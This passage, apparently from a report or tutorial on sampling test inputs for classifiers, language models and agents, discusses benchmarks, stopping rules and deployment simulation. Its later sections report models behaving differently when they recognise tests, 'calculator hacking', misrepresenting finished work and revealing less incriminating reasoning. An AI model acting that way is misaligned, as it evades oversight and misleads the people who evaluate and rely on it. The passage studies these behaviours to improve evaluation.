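The tasks were also narrow. Every model produced either a class or a number, so failures were easy to define. Asgari and colleagues excluded models that write code because they output long sequences, for which confidence and the other scores have no direct equivalent.

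### Letting each label guide the next

In *active testing*, the tester uses the results so far to decide what to label next. DeepEST does this only in a limited sense, because its selection probabilities depend on the risk scores of the inputs already chosen but not on whether the classifier classified them correctly.

Gradient-based sampling, one of the methods in DeepSample, does use the results. It assigns the next label to the stratum where that label should reduce the variance of the estimate the most. In the version that Asgari and colleagues used, this is the stratum with the highest value of

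Wₕ² V̂ₕ/(nₕ + 1)²,

where V̂ₕ is the estimated variance of the results in stratum h and nₕ is the number of labels it already has.

Suppose the road-sign tester first labels ten daytime and ten night photographs and finds two failures, both at night. The estimated daytime variance is zero, so the formula would give every remaining label to the night photographs. The final estimate would be about 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, instead of 3.8%. This is likely because ten daytime photographs contain no failures 82% of the time. One safeguard is to add an imaginary failure and an imaginary success to each group when estimating its variance. The next label would then go to a daytime photograph.

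MCUCB avoids the same problem by using an upper confidence bound for each group. A group gets more labels if the classifier has often failed on it or if the tester has labeled too few of its photographs to tell how often it fails. A more ambitious version of active testing would train a second model on the labels gathered so far to predict where the classifier fails. The tester would have to record the probability of each draw when making it, since the weights depend on it, and give every remaining photograph a nonzero chance of being drawn.

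### When to stop labelling

A tester looking for failures does not have to fix the labelling budget in advance. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling the inputs with the highest DeepGini scores first and stopping when the next label is no longer worth its cost. If a label costs c and finding a failure is worth v, the tester stops when the chance of a failure drops below c/v. With labels at €1 and failures worth €20, the threshold is 5%. The rule assumes that the failure rate falls as the tester works down the list.

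One stopping rule estimates the current failure rate from the last 20 labels. In a test on 10,000 small photographs, of which the network misclassified 1,196, the rule stopped labelling after 23.5% of the photographs and had found 945 failures, or 79%. The net value was 16,552 units, compared with 13,920 for labelling everything.

The rule stopped too early by its own standard. Another rule in the same experiment, which stops after 50 correct answers in a row, used about 940 more labels and found about 133 more failures. Those extra labels had a failure rate of 14%, almost three times the threshold, and raised the net value to 18,272. The small window is probably part of the reason the first rule stopped too early. The failure rate in 20 labels can only be a multiple of 5%, so any threshold from 1% to 5% means stopping after 20 correct answers in a row, which can easily happen by chance.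 Shen and colleagues found that all thresholds in that range stopped at the same point. The window size is enough to explain this, though they attribute it to sharp drops in the failure rate.

The evidence comes only from image classification. The rule could miss a cluster of high-confidence mistakes far down the list. It also requires a value for how bad a failure is, which is hard to set if one misread sign is harmless and another could cause a crash.

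Stopping early is riskier when the aim is to estimate an error rate. A tester who labels random photographs and stops at 50 if none has failed will estimate an error rate of 0% about one time in seven, although the true rate is 3.8%. Calculating the number of labels beforehand is safer. At this error rate, a 95% margin of error of one percentage point requires about 1,400 random labels, and halving the margin requires four times as many.

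### Choosing a design and spotting misuse

For estimating only an error rate, it is hard to do much better than simple random sampling, which needs no assumptions about where the failures are. Stratifying by known conditions or by spread-out risk scores can improve the estimate a little. A tester who only wants failures to study should start with the inputs that have the highest DeepGini or surprise scores and skip any that closely resemble inputs already chosen. Two good choices for serving both aims are the even split of day and night and sampling in proportion to risk with a fifth of the draws made at random.

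Only the photographs on which two classifiers disagree can affect the difference in their accuracy, because when both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose they disagree on 3% of the pool, and the tester labels 200 random photographs from that 3%. If the first classifier is right on 110 and the second on 70, the first is more accurate by an estimated 0.03 × 40/200, or 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

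The most common misuse is to report a classifier's raw accuracy on a test set chosen to expose its failures. A reader can often detect this by comparing the test set with the pool it came from. If the classifier's average confidence is 60% on the test set and 97% on the pool, its raw accuracy on the test set does not apply to the pool.

Weighted estimates need two further checks. First, the weights should reproduce known facts about the pool. If a tenth of the pool is night photographs, their weighted share of the sample should be close to a tenth. Second, the tester should check whether a few inputs dominate the result, using the *effective sample size*, (∑ wᵢ)²/∑ wᵢ². If one photograph has a weight of 100 and the other 199 have a weight of 1, the effective size is about nine, and the estimate is about as reliable as one from nine labeled photographs chosen at random.

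A set chosen for one classifier can also distort comparisons with later versions. If the tester picks photographs by the old classifier's DeepGini scores, the set will over-represent photographs that classifier tends to get wrong. A retrained version with the same overall accuracy will usually make some of its mistakes on other photographs, so it will score better on this set. A company that reuses the set for every release could therefore report an improvement when overall accuracy hasn't changed.

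## Choosing inputs for language models and agents

The sampling designs for classifiers rely on somebody marking each output right or wrong, which takes seconds for a road sign. Suppose the road-sign company also builds an assistant on a language model to answer drivers' questions. A driver asks why a yellow light has come on. The assistant could list the common causes, ask what the symbol looks like, or advise the driver to stop and check the manual. All three replies may be acceptable, and a long reply can be mostly right but contain one dangerous statement. The oracle is now a person's judgement, and people disagree about which replies are acceptable.

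The inputs are also harder to describe. Drivers may ask the assistant about warning lights, parking fines or a rash, so nobody can write a complete operational profile of their questions in advance.

In a conversation, later inputs depend on earlier outputs. If the driver has four plausible messages at each turn and the assistant has four plausible replies, five exchanges can unfold in about a million (16⁵) ways. A recorded conversation with an old assistant stops being a realistic test of a new one at the first point where the new one would have answered differently. The same problem affects an *agent*, a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, because each command it runs can change the files it works on next.

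Users also adapt to the system. Drivers who get good answers about warning lights will start asking about repairs, and those who get bad answers may stop asking. The target population therefore depends partly on the system under test, whereas improving a classifier does not change how snowy the roads are.

### How benchmark makers choose their tasks

Testers of language models usually start from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing many models. A benchmark has *construct validity* if its scores are evidence about the ability its makers wanted to measure. For example, a high score on a reasoning test should not come from memorised exam answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for this property in *Measuring what Matters*.

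They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts then recorded, among other things, how each benchmark's makers had chosen its tasks.

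| Way of choosing tasks | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a space of tasks and pick items from it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| By criterion: keep every item that meets set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| By convenience: take a dataset that is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a space of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Nearly two in five benchmarks included tasks chosen for convenience, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between the first and second reviewers on 46 of the papers averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences.

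Test inputs chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative. For example, problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy because contestants may not use calculators. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to draw tasks by random or stratified sampling and to check the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets. A small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one. They also suggest including tasks that test known weaknesses of language models. For example, small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, but human exams rarely ask the same question in several phrasings.

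Random sampling needs a list to draw from. Nobody has a list of all reasoning problems, so benchmark makers have to decide which problems to include in the list they sample from.

### Logs, occupations and written rules

Conversation logs are the most direct record of what people ask and in what proportions, but most are private. WildChat, a public log, has 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers collected them by offering free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note that these volunteers may have avoided sharing sensitive matters. About 67% of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Logs also lack correct answers and show only what people already use these systems for.

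Labour statistics can fill that last gap, because they cover the work people do whether or not they already use AI for it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI, covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it uses the occupations that earn the most in total wages and are mainly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks are digital after weighting by importance, relevance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation based on their own work, 1,320 in all, and matched them to an official list of what people in that occupation do. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

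Other experts graded a subset of 220 tasks by comparing a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models are much stronger than those of 2025, but the sampling method is still useful.

GDPval is a coverage set, with the same number of tasks for each occupation regardless of its size. Anyone estimating how a model would do on an average hour of office work has to reweight the results. The tasks within each occupation are also not a random sample, because the experts chose which of their own work to turn into tasks. The instructions supply all the necessary context, whereas in a real job it often takes effort to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some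 of that context, the models did worse. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require talking to other people or using proprietary software.

The third source is a published statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It is the closest to the parcel company's price list, because each rule suggests both a prompt and a standard for judging the reply. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives an example. OpenAI turned the Model Spec's principles for teenagers into more detailed policies, then tested the model against them in six categories, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. The prompts came from difficult real conversations, and OpenAI warns that the scores do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in typical use.

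Rules can also conflict. If a driver asks the assistant how to get home after two glasses of wine without passing a police check, one principle may favour respecting an adult's choices and another preventing harm. A document with 50 principles has 1,225 pairs to examine, and each pair could conflict in many situations. In 2025 a group led by Jifan Zhang generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of the scenarios. This suggests that the written rules leave room for interpretation, though models from different companies may also differ because the companies want different things. The scenarios are useful for finding failures, but nobody knows how often users create such conflicts.

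### Shortening a benchmark

Running a large model on a large benchmark takes a lot of computing time, even when the correct answers are already known. One model with 176 billion parameters needed 4,200 hours of processor time for a single collection of tests. Researchers have therefore tried to replace thousands of questions with a few dozen. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

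The usual method starts with older models that have already answered every question. The tester picks a small set of questions, often by grouping those that the same models tend to get right, then fits a statistical model that relates results on the small set to the full score. A new model answers only the small set, and the statistical model predicts its full score.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. Each method could use 50 questions per new model. In one experiment, they split the models into old and new at random. In the other, the old models were the worst half and the new ones were the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a better model. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

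| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models better than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random average with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the models were similar, simple regression on random questions did better than most methods that select questions carefully. The choice of questions mattered little, and most of the gain came from learning how scores relate. That relationship did not hold for better models, and nearly every method did worse on them than a plain average.

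The exception, *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), uses the older models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Let N be the number of questions in the benchmark and n the number the new model answers. The estimate is

observed score + ((N − n)/N) × (predicted score on the other questions − predicted score on the sampled ones).

Suppose a model scores 60% on a sample of 50 questions from a set of 10,000. A predictor trained on older models' results expects it to score 62% on those 50 and 58% on the others. The sample was therefore slightly easy, and subtracting the 4-point difference gives a corrected estimate of about 56%. If the predictor underestimates a better model by the same amount on both sets of questions, the error cancels out.

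Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their average errors do not quite support this for similar models, where regression on 50 questions was off by 2.9 points and a plain average of 100 questions by 3.3. A larger random sample is still the safer choice for a model that may be better than its predecessors. With 200 questions, the plain average was off by about two points in both experiments.

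Newer methods predict a model's results on a benchmark it has not been run on. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests this on 133 targets, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) covers cases where few models have answered the same questions. Both use the model's results on other benchmarks and the results of other models. This can save money on routine comparisons, but a model that is unusually bad at one skill would probably still get a normal predicted score for it.

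### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Even an exact score on every question doesn't show how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

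The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy affects the margin of error. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always gets the same 160 right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and running the test again would give the same result. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. The 95% margin is then about 5.5 points either way, and only new questions would narrow it.

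Two models may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence that one is better in general remains weak. A company choosing between them for its drivers cares about which is better in general.

NIST tested its methods with 22 language models on three benchmarks. It recommends considering a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. This usually gives narrower margins of error than a plain average but requires more assumptions. The same analysis can separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, table reading and logical fallacies. They did much better on some table questions than on others but tended to answer each one consistently, whereas on the fallacies the same model was more likely to be right on one attempt and wrong on the next.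 A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on more table questions, but may also need repeated runs on the fallacies.

These margins hold only if the benchmark questions resemble a random sample from the population of interest. The construct-validity review found that few benchmark makers choose questions that way.

### When members of the public ask the questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether users can get the right answer from a model that is able to produce it. Each of the 1,298 participants in the UK received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right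 action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
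|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models advising a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group did better than the people with a language model at naming conditions, and about equally well at choosing an action.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out symptoms the model needed. The models' responses included a relevant condition in about 69% of all conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. Participants also often did not pick the right one of the model's suggestions. Small differences in wording could change the advice as well. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

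Neither of the cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these failures. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. The simulated patients were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Scenarios in which simulated patients struggled to choose the right action were only slightly harder for people, and for naming conditions, the difficulty for simulated patients was unrelated to the difficulty for people.

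The study is limited because its participants were only pretending to be ill, it covered just ten scenarios, and its models date from 2024. Newer models ask better questions, which may help, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher exam scores will carry over to real users. A complete, well-written description of symptoms represents a doctor's notes rather than a patient's message. For the same reason, testers need to recruit drivers to find out how well the car assistant will work for them.

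### Inputs that look like tests

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises an input as a test, a problem that a road-sign classifier does not have. OpenAI reports that this *evaluation awareness* has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended.

Suppose an assistant gives reckless advice in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, the measured rate of reckless advice will be 0.01%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct this estimate. Weighting would not correct it either, because it can adjust the proportions of topics but not a feature that nearly all the test prompts share.

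Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. For each of six kinds of test, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

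A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of its written reasoning, compared with 0.018% in real use and never in ordinary maths and coding tests. Unrealistic inputs therefore matter much less when measuring whether a model can solve a problem than when measuring whether it behaves well when nobody is checking.

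### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations provide the most realistic inputs, and OpenAI can test an unreleased model on them using a method that Williams and colleagues call *deployment simulation*. They pick a random user message from recent conversations with the current model, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of how common it will be after release, and OpenAI can later check the forecast against real use.

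They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and later rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused problems before, did so in seven.

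A simpler forecast assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. It was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many of the rates had hardly changed. Where the rates had changed more, the simulation had the smaller error in eight of 11 cases.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model, so that differences in what users asked could not affect the result. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real technical set-ups, which engineers may be able to fix. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been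 a factor of about 2.5.

The replayed conversations are not a random sample of all use. They come only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and people who opt out may well discuss more sensitive things. The sample also excludes business customers, temporary chats, software that connects to the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. OpenAI removed identifying information before the analysis and published only totals.

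Each replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. The medical study found much of the trouble in users' reactions. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early trials, but simulated users may differ from real ones as much as the simulated patients did.

Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because the conversations are private. WildChat is a partial substitute. Although its conversations were two to three years old, forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds.

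### Agents and the tools they use

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the tester has to recreate the files, websites and services the agent used. Running an untested model on the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff and gave the imitator a copy of the code from the time of the task, records of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of a task from a simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real continuation in 11.6% of cases when the imitator lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. This is encouraging, but the judge and the imitator both used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws that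 another model or a person would notice.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, whose work may not resemble customers' work. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to less visible evidence of misbehaviour.

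Other tests in the card show the bias from reusing a set chosen for an older model. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that existing models had handled badly, and its prompts for bypassing safeguards were designed to work against earlier models. According to the card, older models are expected to score lower on the bypass prompts. Comparisons on these sets are therefore weaker evidence of progress than the simulation.

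### Failures too rare to sample

A failure has to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have less than a 10% chance of including it, but a popular assistant could reach 10 million conversations quickly.

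They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as a tester can do with night photographs. This works only if the old conversations include the situation being tested. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. People had little reason to ask earlier models for that, so their logs would contain few requests that show how a more capable model responds. Testers have to write such inputs themselves, and models recognise hand-written inputs as tests far more easily than they do real conversations.
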